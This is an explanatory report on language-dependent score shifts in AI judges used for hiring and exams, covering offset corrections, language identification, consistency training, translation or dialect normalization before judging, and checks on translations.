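offset(*ℓ*) = mean(*ℓ*) − overall mean

corrected score = raw score − offset(*ℓ*)

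Suppose the call center now accepts Tamil too, and its judge scores the same 200 answers in all three languages. The averages are 3.9 in Hindi, 3.5 in Tamil and 3.4 in English, for an overall average of 3.6. The offset is +0.3 for Hindi and −0.2 for English. Subtracting it lowers a Hindi answer from 3.8 to 3.5 and raises an English answer from 3.6 to 3.8. With a cut-off of 3.7, the correction makes the Hindi answer fail and the English answer pass. The call center would get the same result by leaving the scores alone and using cut-offs of 4.0 for Hindi and 3.5 for English.

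The correction makes scores comparable across languages, but it doesn't show which languages the judge had scored correctly. The call center should choose its cut-off again afterward, using answers that people have graded.

### Why live applications give the wrong offset

A parallel set costs money, so an employer may want to calculate the offsets from real applications instead. But the average score of real Hindi applications reflects both the judge's bonus and the quality of the answers. Suppose the judge has no bias, and Hindi applicants average 3.9 because they have more experience with customers. The formula would still subtract 0.3 points from each of their scores, penalizing them because their group writes better answers. Accepting the top 30% in each language has the same flaw.

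Language shopping would distort these averages too. If applicants with weak answers switch to Hindi for the bonus, the Hindi average falls, the estimated offset shrinks, and part of the bonus remains after the correction.

Even offsets from a parallel set apply only to the judge, instructions and kind of answer they were measured with. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) covers four judges, 27 languages and about 1.07 million scores. Writing the instructions in the language of the content raised some judges' scores and lowered others', and averaging across judges hid these differences. M-Prometheus scored safety answers lower in Hebrew than in English, so subtracting a Hebrew bonus measured on other judges would increase its bias.

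In the United States, Title VII prohibits employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of national origin. Correcting a measured scoring error associated with a text's language is arguably different, but an employer should get legal advice before relying on that distinction.

### What an offset leaves uncorrected

Zhou and colleagues tested offsets on their four reward models, with the cut-off at the median score. The offsets reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 60.9% on average. The table shows the gap between the most and least accepted of the 23 languages, in percentage points.

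| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 33.8 | 13.5 |
| Harder chat | 43.0 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 |

The offsets came from the same answers they were used to correct, so the reduction would probably be smaller on new answers. But much of the remaining gap may be due to chance. Each test had only 100 answers per language, and a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed scores suggests that the highest and lowest of 23 acceptance rates would differ by about 10 points even if the judge favored no language.

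An offset also can't correct a bias that varies from answer to answer. Suppose the judge scores a story about a late refund half a point higher in Hindi than in English, and a story about a broken phone half a point lower. The differences cancel in the average, so the offset is zero and corrects neither score. Zhou and colleagues found that, after subtracting the offsets, such interactions between language and item made up 18.8% of the remaining variance in scores (10.8% to 25.3% depending on the model). Uneven translations may account for some of this. After the correction, an applicant who can see her score in both languages can still keep the better one, although knowing only that the judge favors Hindi no longer helps her.

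Scores also vary more in some languages than in others. After the correction gave English and Hindi the same mean, the standard deviation was still 5.92 in English and 4.70 in Hindi. This hardly matters at a cut-off near the mean. But if scores are normally distributed and an employer sets the cut-off 6 points above the mean, about 16% of English answers pass and about 10% of Hindi ones. A selective employer who corrects only the mean could therefore replace a bias toward Hindi with a bias toward English.

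The employer could rescale the scores so that every language has the same standard deviation as well as the same mean. But if Hindi scores are bunched together because the judge is poor at distinguishing good Hindi answers from bad ones, stretching them would magnify its mistakes. A different cut-off wouldn't make the judge better at distinguishing them, and a higher one would reject more good answers along with the bad ones.

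### How exam designers compare languages

Organizations that give the same exam in several languages have worked on this problem for decades. If students who take the Spanish version score higher, they may know more, or their version may be easier. A method called equating separates the two explanations with anchor questions, which appear in both versions. Suppose the Spanish group scores 8 points higher overall, but its lead on the anchor questions corresponds to 3 points on the whole exam. The exam's designers would attribute 3 points to knowledge and the other 5 to an easier version.

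A parallel set serves the same purpose for an AI judge. If real Hindi applications score 0.8 points higher than English ones, and the Hindi versions in the parallel set score 0.5 points higher than the English versions, about 0.3 points reflect better answers. AI judges are easier to test this way than students, because a bilingual student who takes both versions of an exam may remember the questions, while an employer can give a judge each version in a fresh session.

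In a translated exam, the anchor questions are also translated, which makes some of them harder or easier. To find these questions, designers test for differential item functioning by comparing students who have the same total score but took different versions. Suppose that among students with 30 points out of 40, 80% of the English group and 60% of the Hindi group answer one question correctly. The odds of a correct answer are 4 to 1 in the first group and 1.5 to 1 in the second, a ratio of 2.7. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines these ratios across all levels of total score. If the combined ratio is far from 1, the designers check the translation and may drop the question or treat it as a different question in each language.

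The call center could check its four criteria in this way. Among Hindi and English answers with the same total, the Hindi answers might consistently score lower on one criterion, perhaps because the judge mistakes polite phrasing for evasion. But a bonus for one language that raises all four scores equally would also raise the total, so this check would miss it. Matching answers by human grades instead of the judge's total avoids the problem.

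A correction that Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, propose for AI judges has a similar blind spot. It needs no human grades, only several judges that score the same items in every language. For each judge and language, it calculates

adjustment = cell mean − judge's mean − language's mean + overall mean

and subtracts the result from the judge's scores in that language. In this made-up example, both judges favor Hindi, but judge A does so more.

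| Judge | English, before | Hindi, before | English, after | Hindi, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.40 | 3.90 | 3.45 | 3.85 |
| B | 3.40 | 3.70 | 3.35 | 3.75 |

The judges now all give Hindi answers 0.4 points more than English answers with identical content. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't remove a shift that all judges share. Most judges score Hindi higher, so the method would leave much of the advantage that people seek by switching languages.

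The correction reportedly raised a panel of five judges' agreement with human preferences from 68.7% to 76.6%. That gain is hard to explain, because for each language the five judges' adjustments add up to zero and should cancel when the panel averages its scores. Rounding may have broken some ties, which had counted as disagreements.

### When software gets the language wrong

To apply an offset, the employer has to know which language an answer is in. Zhou and colleagues showed how this can fail when texts mix English and Hindi. They set separate cut-offs for one reward model so that half of the English-only texts and half of the Hindi-only texts passed. The English cut-off was 8.6 points lower because the model scores English more harshly. A standard language identification tool, langdetect, labeled 44% of the mixed texts as English, and 75% of the mixed texts passed when judged by the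 English cut-off.

That 75% doesn't describe all mixed texts. If mixed texts with other labels passed at the usual rate of 50%, about 61% of all mixed texts would pass. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many would have passed under a cut-off made for mixed text, so the wrong label may not explain the whole increase.

Language identification works very well on clean text in one language. *MixLID* (Hong, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.8% accuracy across 110 languages on professionally translated sentences and about 97% across 58 languages on web text. Older tools do worse on web text. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them in the languages they support, and most had F1 scores below 70. F1 combines the share of a language's texts that a tool finds with how often it is right when it names that language, and a perfect score is 100. GPT-5, a large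 general model, did no better than the specialized tool GlotLID, scoring 91.8 to GlotLID's 93.5 on a sample from several tests in 76 widely supported languages.

Mixed text is much harder for most language-identification tools, which usually assign one language to a whole text. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) checked whether each tool's two most probable languages were the two in the text. No tool identified both languages in more than 16% of the texts for any language pair, and the best result for English and Hindi was 0.4%.

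MixLID labels each word or piece of a word instead. It labeled 93% of them correctly on average across 11 language pairs, compared with 34% to 72% for three earlier tools. But part of its training data came from the same collection as this test, and none of the 11 pairs included Hindi. An employer in Delhi would need to test it on local text before relying on it.

The call center could avoid much of this by asking applicants to declare their language. Someone who knows the cut-offs could still declare a Hindi answer as English, which would be worth half a point in the earlier example. Software can easily catch this when the answer is entirely in Hindi, so the call center would need to check only the answers where the software detects a different language from the one declared.

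Mixed-language answers could form a separate class with its own offset, estimated from a parallel set that includes mixed versions. However, an answer with two Hindi words and one that is half Hindi may need different offsets. Applying the strictest cut-off to every mixed answer would deter gaming, but it would also penalize people who normally mix languages.

Human review is the better choice when mixed answers are rare. If applicants mixed languages as rarely as the students in Curaçao and Aruba did, a call center with 300 applicants would have to review only 5 to 10 answers. Human review would cost far more where mixing is common or on a platform with millions of posts, and a separate class may be the only practical option there.

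### Training judges to be consistent

Developers can try to remove the shift from the judge itself, which would make language identification unnecessary. In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained judges on examples in English, French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi. For each language except English, a language model wrote responses meant to deserve every score from 1 to 5, so the judges saw the whole range of quality. The largest judge chose the better response 77% of the time on a test in up to 18 languages, compared with 68% for the model it started from. On another test, in 23 languages, accuracy fell from 81% to 80%.

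These are pairwise accuracies, and later tests by Zhou and colleagues show that the shift remained. M-Prometheus gave the same weak answers an average score of 2.50 in Italian and 3.18 in Hindi across their four tasks. That gap of 0.68 points is larger than those of the other three chat models, which ranged from 0.49 to 0.61. But M-Prometheus had the smallest gap of the four between Hindi and English, at 0.26 points. The models also differ in size and origin, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training.

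*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) compares small judges trained on one language with judges trained on English, Spanish and Basque together. Training on all three raised the correlation with reference scores from 0.72 to 0.77 in Basque and from 0.77 to 0.79 in Spanish, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.79 in English. Correlation can't reveal a uniform shift in one language's scores, because adding half a point to every Basque answer leaves it unchanged. Training can also create a new bias. When the researchers tested a large judge on unfamiliar material, it gave the top score to more answers after each round of training.

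Zhou and colleagues didn't test the balanced preference data they recommend, and there is a mathematical reason to doubt that it would be enough. Many reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same request, using the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

As in pairwise tests, a bonus for every Hindi answer cancels out when both answers are in Hindi, so it leaves the probability unchanged. Balanced data may help the model distinguish good Hindi answers from bad ones, but pairs within one language don't directly train it to remove the bonus.

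A developer could train the judge to score an answer consistently across languages. During training, the judge would score the same answer in two languages and receive a penalty that grows with the difference between the scores. The training would also need to reward accuracy, because otherwise the judge could avoid the penalty by giving every answer the same score.

Developers have tried similar penalties on models that answer questions. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, penalize a model when its responses to equivalent prompts differ between languages, and also when it moves too far from its original behavior. This made several models more consistent across 26 languages. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for reaching the same final answer in every language.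 The target is either the English answers or the combined answers from all languages. For a judge, the first target would hold Hindi applicants to the stricter English standard, and the second would hold all applicants to a standard in between.

No published study seems to have measured whether such a penalty reduces an AI judge's score shifts. The closest result comes from SEMJ, a multilingual check by Fu and Lu that involves no training. It raised a small model's kappa from 0.22 to 0.39 on one test, but only for yes/no verdicts on questions with known answers.

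## Translating or standardizing the input before it is judged

An offset changes the score after the judge has read the answer. The call center could instead change what the judge reads, by translating every answer into English first. An applicant who writes in Hindi for the bonus would then gain little from it, because the judge would never see her Hindi. Canonicalization means converting every input to one language or standard form in this way. It has five steps:

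1. The call center stores an exact copy of the answer.
2. Software translates the answer into English, or rewrites a dialect in the standard variety.
3. A check compares the two versions and sends doubtful ones to a bilingual employee.
4. The judge scores the converted version.
5. If the applicant appeals, a bilingual employee reads the stored original and decides.

A language model can translate an answer that mixes Hindi and English without a label for either language, so translation avoids most of the language identification that offsets require.

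Some conversions are much simpler than translation. In 2018, software for PISA, an international student test, scored about a quarter of the written answers by matching them exactly with answers that already had verified scores. *Operational Automatic Scoring of Text Responses ePIRLS* (2024) cites a 2021 study by Zehner and colleagues in which standardizing the text first let software score 5.1% more answers but lowered accuracy by 0.5%.

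### English instructions for every language

An employer can also standardize the judge's instructions without changing applicants' answers. If the rubric is always in English, an applicant can't get a more lenient Hindi rubric by answering in Hindi.

Zubiaga and colleagues tested this with small judge models that scored answers in languages including Spanish and Basque. They trained some judges with translated rubrics and others with English ones. All of them did better when tested with English rubrics, which the researchers call "not only sufficient but often preferable". In those tests, the scores of judges trained on English rubrics had a correlation of 0.73 with the reference scores, compared with 0.56 for judges trained on translated rubrics.

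This advantage largely disappeared on material unlike the training data. The judges trained on English rubrics gave too many 1s and 5s on that material, and their mean squared error was 4.42, compared with 2.96 for the others. These are typical errors of about 2.1 and 1.7 points on a five-point scale. Stories about angry customers would be unlike most judges' training data, so a call center can't rely on the gain.

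The language of the instructions hardly mattered for Jev, which needs no such training. Its accuracy on exam answers was nearly the same either way, and Liu and colleagues found that it chose the better of two chatbot responses 67.4% of the time with English instructions and 67.0% with translated ones. But translating the instructions made the input 13.5% to 38.6% longer, depending on the task, and users pay by length, so Liu and colleagues recommend English instructions by default. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) also uses English instructions, but does so to keep a badly translated prompt from affecting the verdict.

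The answer's language affects the judgment even when the instructions are in English. Jev had English instructions and still accepted more wrong answers in low-resource languages.

### An English model answer

An AI judge can also compare an answer in its original language with a reference answer in English. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs*, trained a family of small judge models called Hercule to do this in Bengali, German, French, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu. Hercule's agreement with the intended scores, measured by weighted kappa, averaged 0.73, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o.

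Much of that lead probably comes from training, since Hercule was trained on 100,000 graded examples in each language and GPT-4o on none. The researchers also trained versions without a model answer, which lowered kappa by 0.06 to 0.09. In French, the only language where they tried translating the model answer, kappa was 0.73 with the translation and 0.75 with the English original. Having a model answer therefore matters more than which language it is in. The call center can't easily use this method, because there is no single correct story about an angry customer.

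Leaving the answer in its original language can also make it too long for the judging model. Hercule's underlying model splits Telugu into so many tokens that about 20% of the Telugu examples exceeded its length limit. English translations would have used fewer tokens.

Mohammadkhani and Beigy (2025), in *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges*, translate the question and the response into English to draw up a checklist, then give the judge that checklist with the untranslated text, "to avoid translation bias". On reasoning questions in 11 languages, this raised a small model's average accuracy from 64% to 77%. On chat responses, it raised the average from 72% to 75%, but accuracy in German fell from 75% to 60%. They did not have the judge score the translated text for comparison, so the results can't show whether using the untranslated text avoided any bias.

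### Judging the translation and the original

Samway and colleagues made the most direct comparison in their study of human rights. Their main results rest on English translations of opinions that models wrote in other languages. To check this method, they had one model, Gemma 3, score both the translations and the originals. For the better-resourced languages, the two sets of scores had similar distributions. In Zulu, the translations scored closer to endorsing the restrictions than the originals did, and more of them got extreme scores.

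Samway and colleagues suspect that the translations from Zulu lost information. But a judge that reads Zulu poorly could also have missed how strongly the originals endorsed a restriction. The study has no scores from Zulu readers to settle this. The similar distributions in the other languages are also weaker evidence than they seem, because some verdicts may have risen and others fallen without changing the overall pattern.

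A study of PIRLS, an international reading test, shows signs of such offsetting changes. In *Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Linguistic-Integrated Reliability Audit*, Bezirhan, Jung and von Davier (2026) used more than 160,000 human-scored student answers in 29 languages. They used software, rather than an AI judge, to find the three answers most similar to each one and predict its score from theirs. They ran it once on the original answers and once on English translations by GPT-4.1.

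The two runs predicted the same score for 95.3% of the answers. Overall agreement with the human scores was almost identical, so the changes in the other 4.7% mostly canceled out. That is reassuring for comparing countries, but some individual students' scores still changed. GPT-4.1 also failed to translate 384 answers, which the translation-based run left out. These were only about 0.2% of the total, but Bezirhan and colleagues say such failures usually occur in low-resource languages and those with complex word forms. A school can't leave students out, so it would have to send these answers to a person.

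*Measuring Scientific Understanding Across International Samples* (2023) reports that automatic scores for machine-translated science answers nearly reached the researchers' target, a correlation above 0.9. But a translator could raise every score by the same amount without changing the correlation. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the gap in acceptance rates remains after translation, which is the figure that matters most for language shopping.

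### Rewriting a dialect in the standard variety

Dialect speakers could gain more than most people from converting their input to the standard language, because AI judges penalize dialects in hiring. In *Dialect Normalization using Large Language Models and Morphological Rules*, Dimakis, Pavlopoulos and Anastasopoulos (2025) built a two-step converter for Greek dialects and tested it on regional proverbs.

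In the first step, software applies 14 replacement rules, divided among Northern, Southern and Pontic dialects. In Northern dialects, for example, an unstressed "o" often becomes "u". The rules reverse this only in patterns where the original sound is nearly certain, since many standard words also contain "u". In the second step, a language model rewrites the result in standard Greek. Its prompt includes the region, three examples, and an instruction to keep the style and any word that also exists in standard Greek.

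One Northern proverb shows why the rules help. It means "God and the neighbor", but a model without the rules turned it into "Neither God nor the neighbor". The dialect's word for "the" sounds like "u", and the model apparently misread it as the standard word *oúte*, "neither".

Three native Greek speakers rated the results from 1 to 5 and chose the best version of each proverb. Identical versions could tie, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

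| Converter | Standard form | Meaning kept | Chosen as best for meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with rules | 4.68 | 4.62 | 91.5% |
| GPT-4o without rules | 4.46 | 4.26 | 68.6% |
| Llama 3.1 with rules | 3.10 | 3.00 | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 without rules | 2.52 | 2.34 | 9.7% |

The choice of model mattered more than the rules, which may be less necessary with newer models. The published statistics imply that the raters saw only 27 proverbs. None of the three raters was a native speaker of every dialect, so they may have missed some changes in meaning.

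Without specific instructions, the models tended to treat dialect as informal speech and make it too formal. They also replaced words that the dialect shares with standard Greek, which they should have kept. The instructions were meant to prevent both errors. The main remaining problem was words that exist only in a dialect, because the models had to guess their meaning from context.

Conversion also removed most of the clues to where a proverb came from. Software that guessed the region from the text had an F1 score of 0.33 on the originals and 0.13 on the converted versions. Random guessing among the 23 regions would score about 0.04. This loss is a drawback for studying folklore, but it helps an employer who wants to avoid dialect prejudice. The employer should also not tell the judge that the text was originally in dialect, because such labels can increase the bias.

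### One mixed answer, step by step

Suppose a biology exam asks how water gets from a plant's roots to its leaves, and what else the roots absorb. The answer key gives one point for the vessels that carry the water, one for the leaves losing water and so pulling more up, and one for minerals. A student writes:

"El agua sube por los vasos because the leaves lose water, y eso la jala pa' arriba. The roots también absorben carbon dioxide."

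She deserves two points. She is right about the vessels (*vasos*) and the pull, but wrong about carbon dioxide, which plants take in mainly through their leaves. The school stores her answer, and software translates it into English for the judge. The table shows four possible translations and the points a perfectly accurate judge would give them.

| Translation | What the judge reads | Points |
|---|---|---|
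| Faithful | "Water goes up through the vessels because the leaves lose water, and that pulls it up. The roots also absorb carbon dioxide." | 2 |
| Error repaired | "... The roots also absorb minerals." | 3 |
| Term mistranslated | "Water goes up through the glasses ..." | 1 |
| Style replaced | "Transpiration draws water upward through the xylem vessels. The roots also absorb carbon dioxide." | 2 |

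*Vaso* means both a vessel in a plant and a drinking glass, so the third translation loses the student a point she earned. If the translator makes this mistake and also corrects the student's error, she still gets two points, and nobody can tell from the total that anything went wrong.

The formal version doesn't change her score under this key. But if the key had a fourth point for scientific vocabulary, she would get it for "transpiration", a word she never used. Style could matter more in an essay, since the models Jadhav and colleagues tested deducted one to two points out of ten from informal essays.

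These mistakes are plausible because developers build translation software to produce fluent text. Bezirhan and colleagues warn that this software can smooth out fragments, unusual spelling and mixed languages, and that a short answer's score may depend on a single phrase.

### Checks on the conversion

A common check is back-translation, in which software translates the English version back into the original language and compares the result with what the student wrote. This would catch the repaired error, because "minerals" would come back as *minerales* where she had written "carbon dioxide", but it would miss the mistranslated term, because "glasses" would come back as *vasos*, the word she used. The school needs a glossary for such terms, with "vessel" as the only accepted translation of *vaso* in an answer about plants.

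Automatic similarity scores are too coarse to replace either check. Samway and colleagues translated their English scenarios into seven languages and back, then scored how close the results were in meaning to the originals, with 1 being identical. The average was 0.81 for Zulu and between 0.92 and 0.96 for the other six languages. One Russian scenario scored only 0.14, although every Russian scenario kept at least about two thirds of its wording, so the measure may have failed there. A high score can also mislead, because correcting one wrong word in a long answer barely changes the score.

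To catch repaired errors more reliably, the school can have a second model list the claims in each version separately and then compare the lists. "Roots absorb carbon dioxide" would appear in one list and "roots absorb minerals" in the other. The model should not see the answer key, or it might repair the error as well. The comparison should cover numbers and negations. Checking negations would have caught "neither God nor the neighbor". Numbers should be compared by value and not just by their digits, because "1.500" can mean fifteen hundred in Spain but means one and a half in English.

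The second model should also differ from the translator, since a model that misread the student once may do so again. *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (2025), for example, used GPT-5 and Qwen to check samples of translations made by Google's software.

Telling the translator to preserve mistakes also helps. Doddapaneni and colleagues gave this instruction to the people who corrected the translations of low-scoring answers in their test set.

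Replaced style is harder to detect, because almost every faithful translation changes the wording. The prompt for the Greek converter, which asks the model to keep the style, is a reasonable start. But English answers skip the translator, so they reach the judge with their slang and spelling mistakes. A student who writes clumsy English could then gain by answering in Spanish, because the translator would turn the answer into tidy English. This would still be language shopping, but the advantage would come from the translator instead of the judge.

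The school can test for this with a set of the same answers in both Spanish and English. It translates the Spanish versions into English and has the judge score them alongside the English originals. If the translated answers score higher, the translator is probably improving them. The school could then have software correct spelling and grammar in every answer, including the English ones, wherever the exam doesn't test writing.

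For mixed-language answers, the school should first try adding a few graded mixed-language examples to the prompt, which is simpler than building a system to translate or standardize the input. When Syamkumar and colleagues added three graded Spanish-English answers, AUC on mixed answers rose from 0.69 to 0.85 for Mistral NeMo and from 0.74 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1. They did not test translation, so the two methods still need a direct comparison.

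### When writing is part of the grade

Schools should never translate or standardize students' answers in a test of writing before grading them. A grader can't assess a student's Spanish from an English translation, and if the translator fixed her grammar, she would get credit for skills she doesn't have.

Many exams test both content and writing, and a school can score these separately. For a history essay, the judge can grade the argument from a translation and the writing from the original. The writing score may still depend on the language, but if writing counts for a fifth of the grade, a half-point shift in the writing score changes the total by only a tenth of a point.

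The two parts can't always be separated. In a call center, an employer may be looking for polite phrases, and a literal translation can turn them into hedges. If politeness in Hindi is part of the job, someone who reads Hindi should score it from the original.

### When translation adds more errors than it removes

Translation and judging are both least reliable in languages such as Zulu and Yoruba, which current models handle poorly, so answers in Zulu may need a human grader. Translation works better for Hindi, which did about as well as Arabic and Russian in the back-translation test. Zhou and colleagues found the largest bonus in Hindi, so translation could remove some of the best-documented score shifts.

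Whether to translate also depends on the judge. On exam questions, changing the language changed 2.2% of GPT-6.1's verdicts, 6.6% of Jev's and 14.3% of Qwen3.8-27B's. If translation itself changed about 5% of verdicts, as it changed about 5% of predicted scores in the PIRLS study, it would probably help Qwen, make little difference for Jev and make GPT-6.1 less consistent. This is only a rough guide because the tasks are so different. The balance also varies by language. Jev was much less consistent in Yoruba, so even a mediocre translator might help there.

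The predictability of errors matters as well as the number of changed verdicts. If a judge reliably favors Hindi, an applicant can benefit by writing in Hindi, whereas a translator's occasional mistakes in both directions give her nothing to plan for. An employer mainly concerned about language shopping might accept a few more random errors to remove a predictable bonus.

A thousand exam verdicts cost $0.82 with GPT-6.1 and less than $0.03 with Jev. Translating an answer with a strong model usually costs more than getting a one-word verdict from it, so an employer who would need GPT-6.1 to translate may do better to use it as the judge.

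### Who bears the cost of an English standard

Translating applications into English exposes only applicants who write in other languages to the risk of mistranslation, and they have to spend time on an appeal when it happens. Translation also favors ideas that English expresses easily. But requiring everyone to write in English would burden these applicants more, because they would have to do the translating themselves.

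The call center can reduce the burden by showing applicants the English version of their answer before the judge scores it. Applicants could report translation errors, such as "glasses" for "vessels", but not improve their answers. This helps only people who read some English, so the call center should also offer free appeals and track how often they succeed in each language. The common language doesn't have to be English. A company in Delhi could translate everything into Hindi if its judge separates good answers from weak ones as well in Hindi as in English, though the evidence so far suggests that many judges don't.

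Dimakis and colleagues acknowledge that converting dialects erases social signals and could contribute to the loss of linguistic diversity. They reply that their converter only helps software understand people and doesn't change how anyone writes. They also cite a survey by Blaschke and colleagues (2024), in which German dialect speakers cared more that software understands their dialect than that it replies in it. But that survey covered language technology in general. A job applicant judged on the converted text has more reason to object, especially if she never sees it.
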